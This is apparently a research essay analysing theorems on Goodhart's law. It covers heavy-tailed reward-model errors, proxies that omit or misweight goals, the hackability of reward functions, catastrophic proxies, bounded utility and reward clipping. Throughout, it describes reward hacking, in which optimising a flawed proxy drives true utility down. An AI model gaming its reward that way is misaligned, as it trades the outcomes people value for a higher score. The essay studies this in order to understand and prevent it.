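In a later exchange, a reader concluded that without independence we can predict effectively nothing and can justify virtually any outcome. This is correct if we place no limits on the dependence. In the two-valued example, let the error's tail be 1/x² on good outcomes and c/x² on bad ones. As the threshold rises, average true utility tends to (1 − c)/(1 + c). This limit is 0.5 when c is 1/3 and −0.5 when c is 3, and a positive c can produce any limit strictly between −1 and 1. A theorem that permits any dependence therefore can't establish whether optimisation helps or harms. An author of the post largely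 agreed, and said the result would depend mostly on how good the outcomes with extremely high errors are. He did not expect an outcome that people had overrated by ten trillion points to be especially good.

Experiments with language models provide some evidence on that question. Kwa and colleagues had a language model write 16,000 short texts and found that one reward model's scores for them were approximately normal. Yet Gao and colleagues had earlier found that optimising against small reward models eventually reduces true utility. An independent light-tailed error would not produce that decline, so Kwa and colleagues attribute it to dependence, suggesting that texts with high errors may have features that people dislike. They also mention that the reward models in the earlier experiment may have had heavy-tailed errors. Their own sample can't rule out heavy-tailed errors even for the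 model they tested, because it contains almost no information about scores that occur less than once in 16,000 texts.

A heavy-tailed independent error can make true utility fall from a peak but not below its baseline, so a fall below the baseline would be more informative. In the RLHF experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues, the policy optimised without a penalty fell below the base policy. Selection on an independent error could not have caused this loss, but training can damage a model in ways that selecting from its outputs cannot.

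## How omitted goals and mistaken rankings lead to the worst outcomes

True utility falls below the baseline when the proxy overrates bad outcomes enough for selection to favour them. The theorems about noise have to assume this happens. Other theorems derive it from a specific defect in the proxy, such as a missing goal or a wrong score for a single outcome. In these models, the proxy gives every outcome a definite score, and the optimiser moves towards the outcome with the highest score.

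### A goal that the proxy leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world by a list of attributes, all of which people value and each of which has a lowest possible value. True utility V is continuous and rises whenever one attribute rises and the others stay the same. A cost function also rises with every attribute, and only states within a cost limit are feasible, so the attributes compete for a limited resource. A designer gives a robot a proxy U that rises with some of the attributes and ignores at least one. The robot then changes the world step by step, through feasible states, until U is as high as possible.

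Their Theorem 1 states that if this process settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it further, spend the freed resource on an attribute in the proxy, and score higher.

Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization* (forthcoming in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*), gives a two-attribute example that also applies to the foundation. Here x measures how many papers the foundation's researchers publish, and y measures how significant the papers are. True utility is V = x + y, the resource limit is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, and neither attribute can fall below 0. In the best feasible state, x and y are both 3.32, so V = 6.64.

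If the proxy counts only papers, so that U = x, optimisation pushes y down to 0 and x up to log₂ 19 ≈ 4.25, and V ends at about 4.25. A foundation that started with x and y both at 3 had V = 6 and loses 1.75, while one that started with both at 2 had V = 4 and gains 0.25. The error is X = U − V = −y, so X increases as the papers become less significant.

The result also depends on how low y can go, which might be below 0 if misleading papers do harm. The table gives the final state for different minimum values of y.

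| Lowest possible y | Final x | Final V | Gain from a start at (3, 3) | Gain from a start at (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.00 | 6.00 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 4.17 | 5.17 | −0.83 | 1.17 |
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 | −1.75 | 0.25 |
| −1 | 4.29 | 3.29 | −2.71 | −0.71 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −5.68 | −11.68 | −9.68 |
| −100 | 4.32 | −95.68 | −101.68 | −99.68 |

Theorem 2 generalises the lower rows. It requires that, ignoring the attributes' lowest possible values, the states that satisfy the cost limit and have V ≥ c form a compact (closed and bounded) set for every level c. Moving far enough in any direction then either breaks the cost limit or takes V below c. In the example, x cannot exceed 4.32, so keeping V above c requires y to stay above c − 4.32. Under this condition, for any incomplete proxy, any omitted attribute and any level c, true utility ends at or below c if the omitted attribute can fall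 low enough. If c is set just below the starting utility, true utility therefore ends lower than it started.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell summarise this as a proof that optimising an incomplete proxy leads to "arbitrarily low overall utility". But in any one world where the attributes have fixed minimums, V cannot fall below its value when every attribute is at its minimum. Utility falls without limit only across a series of worlds, like the rows of the table, in which the omitted attribute has a lower and lower minimum.

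The compactness condition is also necessary, in the sense that without it the result fails for at least one incomplete proxy. Neth gives an example with V = x + 2y and the limit x + y ≤ 5. If the proxy is y, optimisation lowers x as far as possible and raises y as far as the limit then allows, which is also the best choice for V. Optimising a proxy that counts only x would still do harm, because the final V is 5 plus the lowest possible value of y, which can be as low as we like.

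Diminishing returns are the usual reason the condition holds. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of an attribute as the extra utility per extra unit of resource spent on it. They prove, with further assumptions about the form of V and the cost, that the condition holds if every attribute's sensitivity falls towards zero as the attribute grows.

"Consequences of Misaligned AI" illustrates its model with a platform that recommends content. The true utility V is the sum of four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. Their squares can add up to at most 100. An equal split gives V = 20. If the proxy is the sum of ad revenue and engagement quality, the optimum sets each of these to 7.07 and the other two to zero, so V ends at 14.1. In the paper's simulation, V first rises and then drops below its starting level, which can only happen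 if it starts above 14.1. This example cannot show a fall without limit, because the cap on the squares prevents any attribute from going below −10.

### When one attribute supports another

A reader of the 2023 forum post on catastrophic Goodhart found Theorem 1 unsurprising and perhaps misleading. The reader argued that the model assigns a cost to every increase in an attribute and so rules out mutually beneficial changes, which clearly occur in the real world.

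The criticism goes slightly too far, because a foundation that starts with x and y both at 2 has unused resources and can raise both to 3.32. The model does exclude attributes that increase the resources available for others. Significant papers might attract extra funding, for example, so that the limit becomes 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20 + 8y. An optimiser that maximises only the number of papers would then choose y = 3.53 and x = 5.20, because a lower y would lose more funding than it saved. V ends at 8.7, far above either starting point, though below the best feasible value of about 9.8.

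So an omitted goal need not fall to its minimum while the optimiser needs it for something else. But if the researchers found funding that did not depend on significance, the original limit would apply again, and y would fall to its minimum.

### What a loss below the start requires

Neth argues that compactness is both too weak and too strong to explain why proxies fail. It is too weak because it holds for both starting points in the example, but only one leads to a loss. The lowest possible value of an omitted attribute may be high enough to prevent a loss.

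This definition is too strong because it excludes every utility function with a finite worst value. But proxies can fail in the same way when utility is bounded. Neth replaces V = x + y with 1/(1 + e^(−(x+y))), which ranks all states the same way but stays between 0 and 1. Optimising for papers leads to the same final state as before, and a foundation that started at (3, 3) again loses utility, falling from 0.998 to 0.986.

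Neth proposes two other conditions. One of them, Minimal Balance, requires that in every feasible state with the highest true utility, at least one omitted attribute is above its lowest value. Under this condition, optimising the proxy misses the best state (Theorem 1). True utility can still rise, as it does for the foundation that starts at (2, 2).

Actual Balance requires that some omitted attribute is above its lowest value in the starting state, and that every feasible state with this attribute at its lowest value is worse than the start. Combined with Theorem 1, it implies that V falls below the baseline. If y cannot fall below 0, the condition holds for a start at (3, 3), because no feasible state with y = 0 has V above 4.25. It fails for a start at (2, 2), where V is 4.

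Actual Balance comes close to assuming the conclusion. Theorem 1 shows that the omitted attributes end at their lowest values, and Actual Balance is the condition that all such states are worse than the start. Neth defends it with the example of a university department that would be worse off if its papers had no significance, however many it published. The condition is most plausible when things are already going fairly well and the omitted attribute is essential. Whether it holds depends on the particular world, so supporting it requires evidence about that world.

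The loss also depends on the proxy staying fixed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a suitable proxy tracks true utility exactly if the robot can hold the omitted attributes constant. Starting from (3, 3), the robot would then raise x to 3.58 and V to 6.58, and stop. A developer can also keep replacing the proxy with one that covers whichever attributes are currently most sensitive. Each step then raises V, as long as the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough.

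Neth objects that this requires measuring every attribute and its effect on true utility, and that a developer who could do this would hardly need a proxy. A weaker remedy is to stop as soon as true utility starts to fall. That requires knowing only whether true utility is rising or falling, but even this is hard to tell if the harm is delayed or has several possible causes.

### Hackable rewards and the direction of change

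Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, drop the assumptions about attributes and resources and ask whether improving the proxy could ever make things worse. They call a proxy U and a true reward V hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

E_π[U] < E_π′[U] and E_π[V] > E_π′[V].

Switching from π to π′ raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. The definition does not set a minimum size for the fall, refer to a baseline, or require that any training process make the switch.

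Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose the true rewards for the three rooms are 1, 1.5 and 3, and the proxy gives 1 for each. This pair of reward functions is hackable, because cleaning the attic and the bedroom earns more proxy reward than cleaning the kitchen alone (2 against 1) but less true reward (2.5 against 3). If the kitchen's true reward were 2.51, the pair would still be hackable, but switching from the kitchen to the other two rooms would lose only 0.01 of true reward. If it were 2, the pair would be unhackable.

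In all three cases, the policy with the highest proxy reward cleans every room, which also earns the highest possible true reward. Fully optimising a hackable proxy can therefore lead to the best possible outcome. The definition of hackability implies only that some change of policy raises proxy reward while lowering true reward.

Hackability is also extremely common. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the robot can choose any randomised policy, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both give the same ranking of all policies or one gives all policies the same value. This is because expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each situation, so unless two such sums increase in exactly the same direction, a small change of policy can raise one and lower the other. The result still holds if the robot can choose only policies whose proxy reward is close to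 the maximum.

For example, suppose cleaning any room earns a true reward of 1, but the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, this pair of rewards is unhackable. If it can randomise, it might switch from always cleaning just the kitchen to cleaning just the attic half the time and nothing otherwise, which raises the proxy from 0 to 0.5 and lowers the true reward from 1 to 0.5. By contrast, Skalse and colleagues show that for any finite set of policies that differ in behaviour, every true reward has a non-trivial unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently.

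Nearly every imperfect proxy is hackable, so knowing that a proxy is hackable doesn't help much in predicting how much harm it will cause. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and stress that hackability does not guarantee hacking. A policy with a low proxy reward and a high true reward makes the pair of reward functions hackable even if training would never find that policy. Their example is a robot that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. They suggest counting only reversals where the true reward differs by more than some minimum.

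Laidlaw and colleagues' definition is closer to a claim about harm, since it requires the optimised policy to do worse than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) compares the two definitions and describes this one as less strict. If the cleaning robot starts out cleaning nothing, optimising any of these proxies can't make it do worse, even though most of the pairs are hackable.

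### One wrong score in a finite world

Cross and colleagues return to the final outcome of optimisation and ask whether a test could screen out dangerous proxies. In their scenario, researchers check that an agent's values are similar enough to human values and then deploy it. A related forum post, *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, compares this to training a model once with RLHF and never realigning it after deployment.

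An optimiser here is a rule that changes a starting distribution over states, depending on its power k. At k = 0 the distribution is unchanged. As k rises, the expected proxy value never falls, and in the limit all the probability concentrates on states with nearly the highest proxy value. One example is to multiply each state's probability by e^(kU) and rescale, which is also the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty with k = 1/β. A proxy is η-catastrophic if every such optimiser leaves expected true utility at or below η in the limit. In a finite world, a proxy is η-catastrophic exactly when every state with the highest proxy value has a true utility of η or less.

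Their example is an agent that controls two switches at a railway junction. Two trains are approaching, and each can go straight or turn. The last column shows an additional proxy for comparison.

| Outcome | True utility | Catastrophic proxy | 0.7-catastrophic proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
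| Both turn and crash | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |

Each proxy is wrong about one outcome in four. If all four outcomes are equally likely at the start, the baseline is 0.5. Unlimited optimisation of the first proxy always causes the crash, which reduces true utility to 0, while unlimited optimisation of the second always makes train 2 turn, which gives 0.7. The second proxy is 0.7-catastrophic by definition, but using it is better than choosing an outcome at random.

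Theorem 4.1 concerns finite worlds in which utilities lie between 0 and 1, no state has a true utility of 1, and not all states are equally good. A proxy passes the test if it differs from true utility on at most a fraction β of the states. Under the theorem, a catastrophic proxy can pass exactly when β is at least 1 divided by the number of states. One mistake is enough because the proxy can give the worst state a score of 1 and agree with true utility everywhere else. If β is smaller, only a proxy identical to true utility passes.

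The railway has four outcomes, so the test excludes the catastrophic proxy only if it allows less than 25% disagreement. With 20 switches there are 1,048,576 configurations, and even a test that allows one error in a million would accept a catastrophic proxy.

Theorem 4.2 covers worlds in which true utility takes at least three values and some states are perfect, meaning that their true utility is 1. A catastrophic proxy can pass exactly when β is at least the number of perfect states plus one, divided by the total number of states. The proxy has to underrate every perfect state as well as overrate the worst state, since otherwise a perfect state would share the highest score. If letting both trains go straight were worth 1, the proxy would need two errors, and a test that allowed only one would exclude it.

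The extra safety comes partly from the definitions. If the proxy could give the crash a score of 2, a single error would again be enough for catastrophe. With a maximum score of 1, a proxy that gives both the crash and the perfect outcome a 1 has only one error and passes the stricter test. Yet an optimiser that starts from equal probabilities and weights states by e^(kU) would end up causing the crash half the time, leaving true utility at 0.5, slightly below the baseline of 0.525. The proxy is still not catastrophic in the formal sense, because a different optimiser could always choose the perfect outcome.

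### Narrow errors and wrong weights

Having many perfect states no longer helps in a continuous world. Cross and colleagues model such a world as a cube with any number of dimensions and require the true and proxy utilities to be continuous and to range from 0 to 1. The test samples states from a probability density and accepts a proxy if the probability that it differs from the true utility by more than α is below β. By Theorem 5.1, every true utility has a catastrophic proxy that passes this test, for any α and β between 0 and 1.

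The proof adds a spike to the proxy at a state where true utility is 0, and makes the spike narrow enough that the chance of sampling it is below β. It also sets the proxy slightly below true utility at the best states, within the permitted error α, so that only the top of the spike scores 1. A second narrow spike, pointing down, gives the proxy a minimum of 0. If there is only one worst state, testing it directly would block this construction, but the proof could instead place the spike at a state that is almost as bad.

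Cross and colleagues also study proxies that include all the attributes people value but weight them wrongly. If the feasible combinations of attributes are bounded, then by Theorem 6.1 an η-catastrophic proxy of this kind exists exactly when some state on the Pareto frontier has a true utility of η or less. The Pareto frontier is the set of states in which no attribute can rise unless another falls.

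Suppose that in the foundation's example y cannot fall below 0, and the proxy includes significance but gives papers four times as much weight, so U = 4x + y. Optimisation ends at x = 4 and y = 2, where V is 6, so a foundation that started at (3, 3) gains nothing. If papers get at least 19 times as much weight as significance, y falls to 0 and V to 4.25, the same result as leaving significance out of the proxy.

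The lowest true utility on this frontier is 4.25, so 4.25 is the lowest η for which an η-catastrophic proxy exists. Even this outcome is a small improvement for a foundation that started at (2, 2). No proxy that values both attributes can lead to the worst feasible state, where x and y are both 0. A fully catastrophic result requires an unusual feasible region, containing a state for which every other state is better in one attribute and worse in another. Cross and colleagues give a tilted rhombus as an example and describe such regions as possible but not very natural.

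These results answer part of Neth's critique. Neth pointed out that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model covers only proxies that ignore some attributes, and that a proxy might include them all but weight them wrongly. Theorem 6.1 covers this second case. The results of Cross and colleagues also apply to bounded utilities, which compactness rules out.

They do not resolve Neth's objection about the starting point. A fully catastrophic proxy ends below the baseline because it leads to the worst possible outcome, but an η-catastrophic one might not. To show a loss using Theorem 6.1, one must also show that η is below the starting utility. Actual Balance plays a similar role for omitted attributes.

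### Whether training would produce such a proxy

Cross and colleagues acknowledge that they prove catastrophic proxies exist, but not that such proxies are likely. They describe the spike in Theorem 5.1 as not particularly natural and expect the most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem is stronger in this respect because, under its conditions, every proxy that omits an attribute leads to a bad outcome once that attribute can fall low enough.

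Estimating the likelihood of a catastrophe requires a probability distribution over the proxies that training might produce. A simple assumption is that the proxy gives a wrong score to exactly one of the four railway outcomes, chosen uniformly at random, and that this score is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Unlimited optimisation then has a 2.5% chance of causing the crash, and the average true utility is 0.825, well above the baseline of 0.5.

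With many states, however, random errors return expected true utility to the baseline, much as heavy-tailed independent noise does. Suppose a network with 20 switches has configurations worth at most 0.9, and the proxy gives random scores to one in 1,000 of them. About 1,050 configurations then have a random score, and roughly 105 of those score above 0.9. The highest-scoring configuration is almost certainly one of these 105, and on average it is no better or worse than a configuration chosen at random. Expected true utility would drop well below the baseline only if the highest wrong scores went mainly to bad states.

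Cross and colleagues would like to replace such assumptions with a preference for simple proxies, since there is evidence that machine learning tends to find simple functions. But the probability of any particular proxy under a simplicity measure depends on the programming language used to define simplicity, so a result would need further assumptions about training.

The forum post *But exactly how complex and fragile?* offers the more optimistic guess that learned values would be much less destructive than values someone had tried to write down. Its analogy is that a person describing a face in words might forget to mention nostrils, whereas a machine-learning system's imperfect idea of a face would usually still look like a face. This is a reason to doubt that training would leave out an entire goal, but it is weaker evidence about unlimited optimisation. An optimiser looks for the highest-scoring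 state, which may be very unlike the states on which the system usually does well.

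## What changes when utility is bounded or unbounded

Depending on the theorem, true utility V can end at its maximum, at its minimum, back at the baseline, or at plus or minus infinity. The range of V partly determines which of these outcomes are possible, so a bound on V can greatly change the wording of a result, even if the proxy and the optimiser stay the same.

### What each bound does

Kwa and colleagues promise "arbitrarily high utility" when the error is independent and light-tailed, which is possible only if V has no upper bound. Suppose the true utility of the foundation's proposals is spread evenly between 0 and 80, so the baseline is still 40, and the reviewer's errors are normal with a standard deviation of 10. The average true utility of the selected proposals is then 76.6 at a threshold of 100 and 78.5 at a threshold of 140. Raising the threshold further brings the average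 closer to 80, but never above it. Getting close to the maximum also requires a light enough tail. If the errors are instead exponential with a mean of 10, the average levels off at about 70.

A lower bound on utility likewise keeps the expected loss finite, but expected utility can still fall to the bound. In Theorem 6 of *On Goodhart’s law, with an application to value alignment*, the error has a heavier tail on worse outcomes, V has no minimum, and expected true utility falls to minus infinity. If no outcome could be worse than −10 and the errors kept the same form, the limit would be −10, because selection would still favour the outcomes with the heaviest error tails, which would be the worst ones.

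The zero-gain limit can occur even when utility V is bounded above or below. Theorem 5 of Kwa and colleagues requires V to have a finite mean and an upper tail sufficiently lighter than the error's. An upper bound on V makes the tail condition easier to meet, because V has zero probability of exceeding the bound.

| Case | V without the bound | V with the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Independent normal error | Rises without limit | Approaches the maximum (upper bound) |
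| Independent error with a heavy enough tail for Theorem 5 | Returns to the baseline | Returns to the baseline (either bound) |
| Heavier-tailed error on worse outcomes, as in Theorem 6 of El-Mhamdi and Hoang | Falls without limit | Approaches the minimum (lower bound) |
| Rare extreme outputs with V = −U, as the KL divergence shrinks to zero | Can fall without limit | Returns to the baseline (lower bound) |

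The last row shows the one place where a lower bound removes the loss altogether. If V has both a minimum and a maximum, and R is the distance between them, a standard result called Pinsker's inequality implies that a policy can't change average true utility by more than

R · √(KL/2).

If V ranges from 0 to 100, a divergence of 0.0105 nats can change its expected value by at most 7.2 points in either direction. The loss has no such limit when V can be arbitrarily low.

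### The zero and the unit are conventions

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if a person's preferences between gambles meet a few consistency conditions, there is a utility function V whose expected value ranks all gambles as the person does. For any positive number a and any number b, aV + b gives the same ranking, so the zero and unit of utility are arbitrary, as they are for temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

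Changing the scale has a simple effect on the gain:

E[aV + b | U ≥ t] − E[aV + b] = a · (E[V | U ≥ t] − E[V]).

The threshold t still refers to the original proxy, so the same outcomes pass. Because b cancels and a is positive, a gain can't become a loss or vice versa, but the utility itself can change sign.

The next table does this for the two-valued examples, in which half the outcomes are good and half are bad. With the independent error, P(X ≥ x) is 1/x² for all outcomes. With the dependent error, it is 1/x² for bad outcomes and 1/x³ for good ones. The threshold is 100 on the original scale in both cases.

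| | Scale from −1 to 1 | Scale from 0 to 1 | Scale from 90 to 110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad outcome | −1 | 0 | 90 |
| Baseline | 0 | 0.5 | 100 |
| Average after selection, independent error | 0.02 | 0.51 | 100.2 |
| Average after selection, dependent error | −0.98 | 0.01 | 90.2 |

"True utility tends to zero" describes the independent case on the first scale and the dependent case on the second. Selection does no better than a random pick in the independent case, while nearly everything it selects in the dependent case is bad. On the third scale, average true utility is not close to zero in either case. The phrase is therefore informative only if the reader knows which outcome has a utility of zero.

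The size of a loss is just as arbitrary. The dependent error lowers the average by 0.98 units on the first scale and 9.8 on the third. On every scale, the average moves 98% of the way from the baseline to the bad outcome. Comparisons like this, which use two named points, don't depend on the scale.

A number that looks harmless can therefore represent a disaster. Suppose a utility function assigns 0 to human extinction and 1 to the best possible future, with a baseline of 0.6. An optimiser that causes extinction reduces true utility by 0.6, but the theorem describing this would refer only to a bounded function and a limit of zero. Wilkinson points out in *In defence of fanaticism* (2022) that an outcome with many happy lives can also have a value of 0.

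Cross and colleagues scale utility differently in finite and continuous worlds. In their finite worlds, 0 is the worst imaginable outcome and 1 is the best, and the available states need not include either. In their continuous worlds, they rescale each utility function so that the worst available state gets 0 and the best gets 1. In both, a "catastrophic" proxy is one that leads to the worst available state, whatever its utility. If the railway in their example had no way to make the trains crash, its worst state would be the one in which only train 1 turns, with a true utility of 0.4. A proxy that always led there would be catastrophic by definition, even though it would only cause a delay.

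### Minus infinity and the choice of utility function

Utility can fall to minus infinity without a disaster, just as it can fall to zero without one. Suppose V is minus the number of spelling mistakes in the foundation's archive, and a system that writes reports for the archive produces more text the harder it optimises. As the number of mistakes grows without limit, V falls without limit, but the result is only a very long archive with many typos.

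This V leaves out nearly everything that matters, but a complete utility function could behave the same way. Suppose it still subtracts one unit for every spelling mistake and a trillion units for extinction. A trillion and one spelling mistakes would then be worse than extinction. Anyone who finds that absurd must limit the total utility that spelling mistakes can subtract, and then mistakes alone can't drive utility to minus infinity. An infinite loss is therefore evidence of a disaster only if the utility function gives its lowest values to outcomes that really are disastrous.

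A nonlinear transformation can turn an infinite expected loss into a finite one. In Theorem 6 of El-Mhamdi and Hoang, −V follows an exponential distribution with mean 1. Define a new utility

W = e^V.

W increases with V, so it ranks outcomes in the same order, but it always lies between 0 and 1. Under the base distribution, W is uniformly distributed over that range, so its baseline is 0.5. If the optimiser still selects on the same proxy, the same outcomes pass each threshold. As the threshold rises, the average of V goes from −1 to minus infinity, while the average of W goes from 0.5 to 0. The same outcomes therefore produce an infinite loss when utility is V and a loss of 0.5 when it is W.

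However, V and W express different preferences about risk, so switching from V to W changes which gambles are worth taking. Compare a certain outcome of V = −3 with a coin toss between V = 0 and V = −8. The coin toss has an average V of −4, so the certain outcome is better under V. The certain outcome has a W of 0.05 and the coin toss has an average W of 0.50, so the coin toss is better under W.

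V and W differ most in how they treat small probabilities. For any certain loss, V allows an outcome so bad that a one-in-a-million chance of it is worse. Under W, a one-in-a-million chance of something terrible lowers expected utility by at most a millionth of a unit. A theorem with a limit of minus infinity therefore relies on a view about extreme risks that its author adopts by choosing the utility function, and the proof does not justify that view.

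Some results hold for every increasing utility function. When the error is independent of V, selection never raises the chance that V falls at or below any given level, and the same is true of W or any other increasing function of V. Selection therefore does no worse on average than a random pick, whatever the shape of the utility function. When the error depends on V, the shape can matter, because selection may make some bad outcomes more likely and others less likely.

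### Averages that depend on rare outcomes

Suppose an optimised policy gives a true utility of 1 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and −10,000 in the remaining case, and the baseline is 0. The average is

0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × (−10,000) = −9.0,

which is a loss below the baseline. If nothing can be worse than −100, the average is about 0.9, which is a gain. The break-even point is −999. Whether this policy counts as an improvement depends entirely on how low the scale goes for an outcome that hardly ever happens.

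Rare good outcomes can affect the average just as much. In the earlier example with two power laws, outcomes with a very high V made up only 1% of the selection at a threshold of 10,000 and 0.1% at a million, but they raised the average to about 170 and 1,700. If the selection stays the same but any value above 1,000 counts as 1,000, the average is about 12 at the first threshold and 2.7 at the second, and it keeps falling towards the baseline of about 1.7 as the threshold rises. The cap therefore changes this case from one with unlimited gain to one with a zero-gain limit.

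Cross and colleagues had to deal with this problem when they defined an optimiser. They require, among other things, that as its power grows without limit:

- the probability that the target value exceeds any level below its highest possible value goes to 1 (property 3);
- the expected target value goes to its highest possible value (property 4).

If the target has no upper bound, the second condition can hold without the first. Suppose an optimiser with power k reaches a state worth k² with probability 1/k and a worthless state otherwise. At k = 1,000, its expected value is 1,000, but it has a 99.9% chance of reaching the worthless state. As k grows, the expected value goes to infinity while the probability of reaching the valuable state goes to zero.

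Kwa and colleagues construct policies whose expected proxy reward rises without limit while their behaviour hardly changes. The chance of a high reward on any one occasion stays close to what it was under the base policy, so these policies fail property 3 and would not count as optimisation in the sense of Cross and colleagues. Conditioning on a rising threshold does count, because every outcome that passes the threshold has a high proxy value.

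If the target has no lower bound, the first condition can hold without the second. For example, an optimiser might reach a state worth 1 with probability 0.999 and a state worth −999 with probability 0.001, giving an expected value of 0. As k grows, the bad state can become rarer and proportionately worse, so the expected value stays at 0 while the probability of the good state rises. Cross and colleagues mention a version in which the expected value falls indefinitely, but another of their conditions, that the expected target value never decreases, rules that out.

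They prove that the two conditions are equivalent for bounded functions. If the target lies between 0 and 1 and its expected value is 0.999, the chance that it is 0.9 or less is at most 1%, because a higher chance would pull the average below 0.999. All their results concern bounded functions, so they don't have to choose between the two conditions.

Philosophers disagree about whether one should accept a gamble that is almost certainly worthless but has a huge expected value, and Cross and colleagues cite both sides. Wilkinson defends what he calls Fanaticism, the principle that for any tiny probability ε and any finite value v, some finite value is so large that getting it with probability ε is better than getting v for certain. His main example is a choice between two charities. A $2,000 donation to the first will certainly save one person from dying of malaria. The same donation to the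 second pays for research into a speculative form of computing, with perhaps a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of leading to infinitely many blissful lives in the distant future. He admits that the second charity intuitively seems to him the worse choice.

He argues that the alternatives are worse, and one of his arguments uses a series of small trades. It seems reasonable to accept a slightly lower chance of success in return for a much larger prize. If each trade cuts the probability by 1%, about 1,375 of them turn a certain prize into a one-in-a-million chance of a vastly larger one. Anyone who refuses that final gamble must either refuse one of the trades or deny that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement.

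A bounded utility function avoids Fanaticism, but Wilkinson objects, among other things, that it makes choices depend on remote events they can't affect, such as how good life was in ancient Egypt. For example, suppose the utility of a total value v is v/(v + 100), which never reaches 1. If the world contains no other value, a certain 10 units is better than a 37% chance of 30 units. If past lives have already contributed 1,000 units, the 37% chance is better. The options add the same amounts of value in both cases, but the past value changes where they fall on the utility curve.

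Cross and colleagues say that "On the Offense against Fanaticism" (2025), by Christopher Bottomley and Timothy Luke Williamson, directly rebuts Wilkinson's argument. They also say Wilkinson claims that a coherent value system requires us to accept such gambles. His stated conclusion is only that Fanaticism is highly plausible compared with what follows from rejecting it.

The dispute affects how to read theorems in which rare outcomes determine the expected value. Someone who accepts the corresponding principle for losses should regard the policy that averages −9.0 as harmful even though it usually helps. Someone who rejects it can consistently prefer that policy to the baseline. A reader needs to know both the expected value and how it arises to decide whether such a result describes real harm.

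### Bounding the reward instead of the utility

A bound on V describes what people value, whereas a bound on U is a feature of the training setup that developers can add. Kwa and colleagues write that a bounded or light-tailed reward function can prevent catastrophic Goodhart. This is right for policies that stay close to the base model. Their rare-outcome construction, with a 0.001 chance of a reward above 10,000, raised the average proxy reward by about 20. If developers clip rewards at 100, so that every higher reward counts as 100, the same policy raises the average by only about 0.1.

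The bound has to apply to each output's reward. Applying a bounded function to the average reward doesn't help, because a single enormous reward will already have raised the average. The bound must also be low enough to rule out extreme rewards. A language model with a limited context can produce only finitely many texts, so its rewards are always bounded. Kwa and colleagues therefore call a reward "effectively" heavy-tailed if it takes large enough values and follows a heavy-tailed distribution over its range. In their experiment with the word "the", responses had at most 256 tokens, yet the proxy reward passed a billion. They say that clipping would have prevented this.

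By contrast, one of the tested reward models seems to have a low maximum reward. A search for the token sequences with the highest reward found one that scored 2.24, against an average of about −0.33 for ordinary texts. A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time would diverge from the base model by 13.35 nats and raise its average reward by only 0.026. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, so others may have much higher rewards.

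Bounding the reward does much less than bounding utility to prevent harm from selection. If developers pass the reward through a function that keeps rising but levels off, such as a sigmoid, the ranking of outputs stays the same. Selecting the top 1% therefore picks the same outputs, and stricter selection leads to the same true utility as before. Clipping the reward does make a difference because it limits how strict selection can be. All outputs above the clipping value tie, so even the strictest selection picks at random among them.

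In the two-valued example with independent errors, clipping the proxy at 2 keeps average true utility at 0.80 however hard the optimiser selects, while clipping it at 100 lets the average fall to 0.02. With the dependent errors, clipping at 2 again gives 0.80, but clipping at 10 lets the average fall to −0.72. To choose a good limit, developers would have to know roughly where true utility peaks. Clipping also can't correct a proxy that gives its highest score to the wrong outcome. In the finite and continuous worlds of Cross and colleagues, even the catastrophic proxies never exceed 1.

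Clipping can also introduce error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose reward should be its profit. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, so if developers clip profits to a fixed interval, the agent may have no reason to avoid a ruinous loss more than a large one, or to prefer a spectacular trade to a good one.

For instance, suppose the reward is clipped to the range from −$1 million to $1 million. One strategy earns $1 million 99% of the time and loses $200 million the other 1%, for an average loss of about $1 million. Another always earns $500,000. After clipping, the first has an average reward of $980,000 and the second $500,000, so the agent prefers the strategy that loses money on average. The unclipped reward would have been exactly right, but the clipped reward overstates the result of the $200 million loss by $199 million.

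Kwa and colleagues think clipping can be safe when the reward isn't the real goal. They cite research on Atari games, where the reward is the change in score, clipped to between −1 and 1. An agent trained this way treats a gain of 1,000 points like a gain of 10. This may do no harm if the score matters only as a way of teaching the agent to play, but if the agent is supposed to get the highest possible score, clipping gives it the wrong target.

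## What a result about infinite optimisation says about finite optimisation

Two error distributions can have the same zero-gain limit but give very different results under any selection that someone could carry out. In the example where true utility V is +1 or −1 with equal probability and the error X is independent of V, selecting the top-scoring 1 in 60,000 outcomes gives an average V of about 0.008 if P(X ≥ x) = 1/x², and about 0.49 if P(X ≥ x) = 1/x⁵. Both averages tend to zero as selection gets stricter, so we can't tell from the limit alone where average V peaks, how quickly it declines, or whether any real system optimises hard enough for the decline to matter.

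### Measuring selection in draws and bits

The share of outcomes that pass is a better measure of strictness than the threshold, because the same threshold can exclude very different shares under different proxies. Keeping a share of 1/N is about as strict as drawing N outcomes and choosing the one with the highest score. This strictness is log₂ N in bits, which is the number of times one has to halve the set of outcomes to reach that share.

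Choosing the highest-scoring of N responses from a language model is called best-of-N sampling. Its KL divergence from the base model is usually calculated as

ln N − (N − 1)/N.

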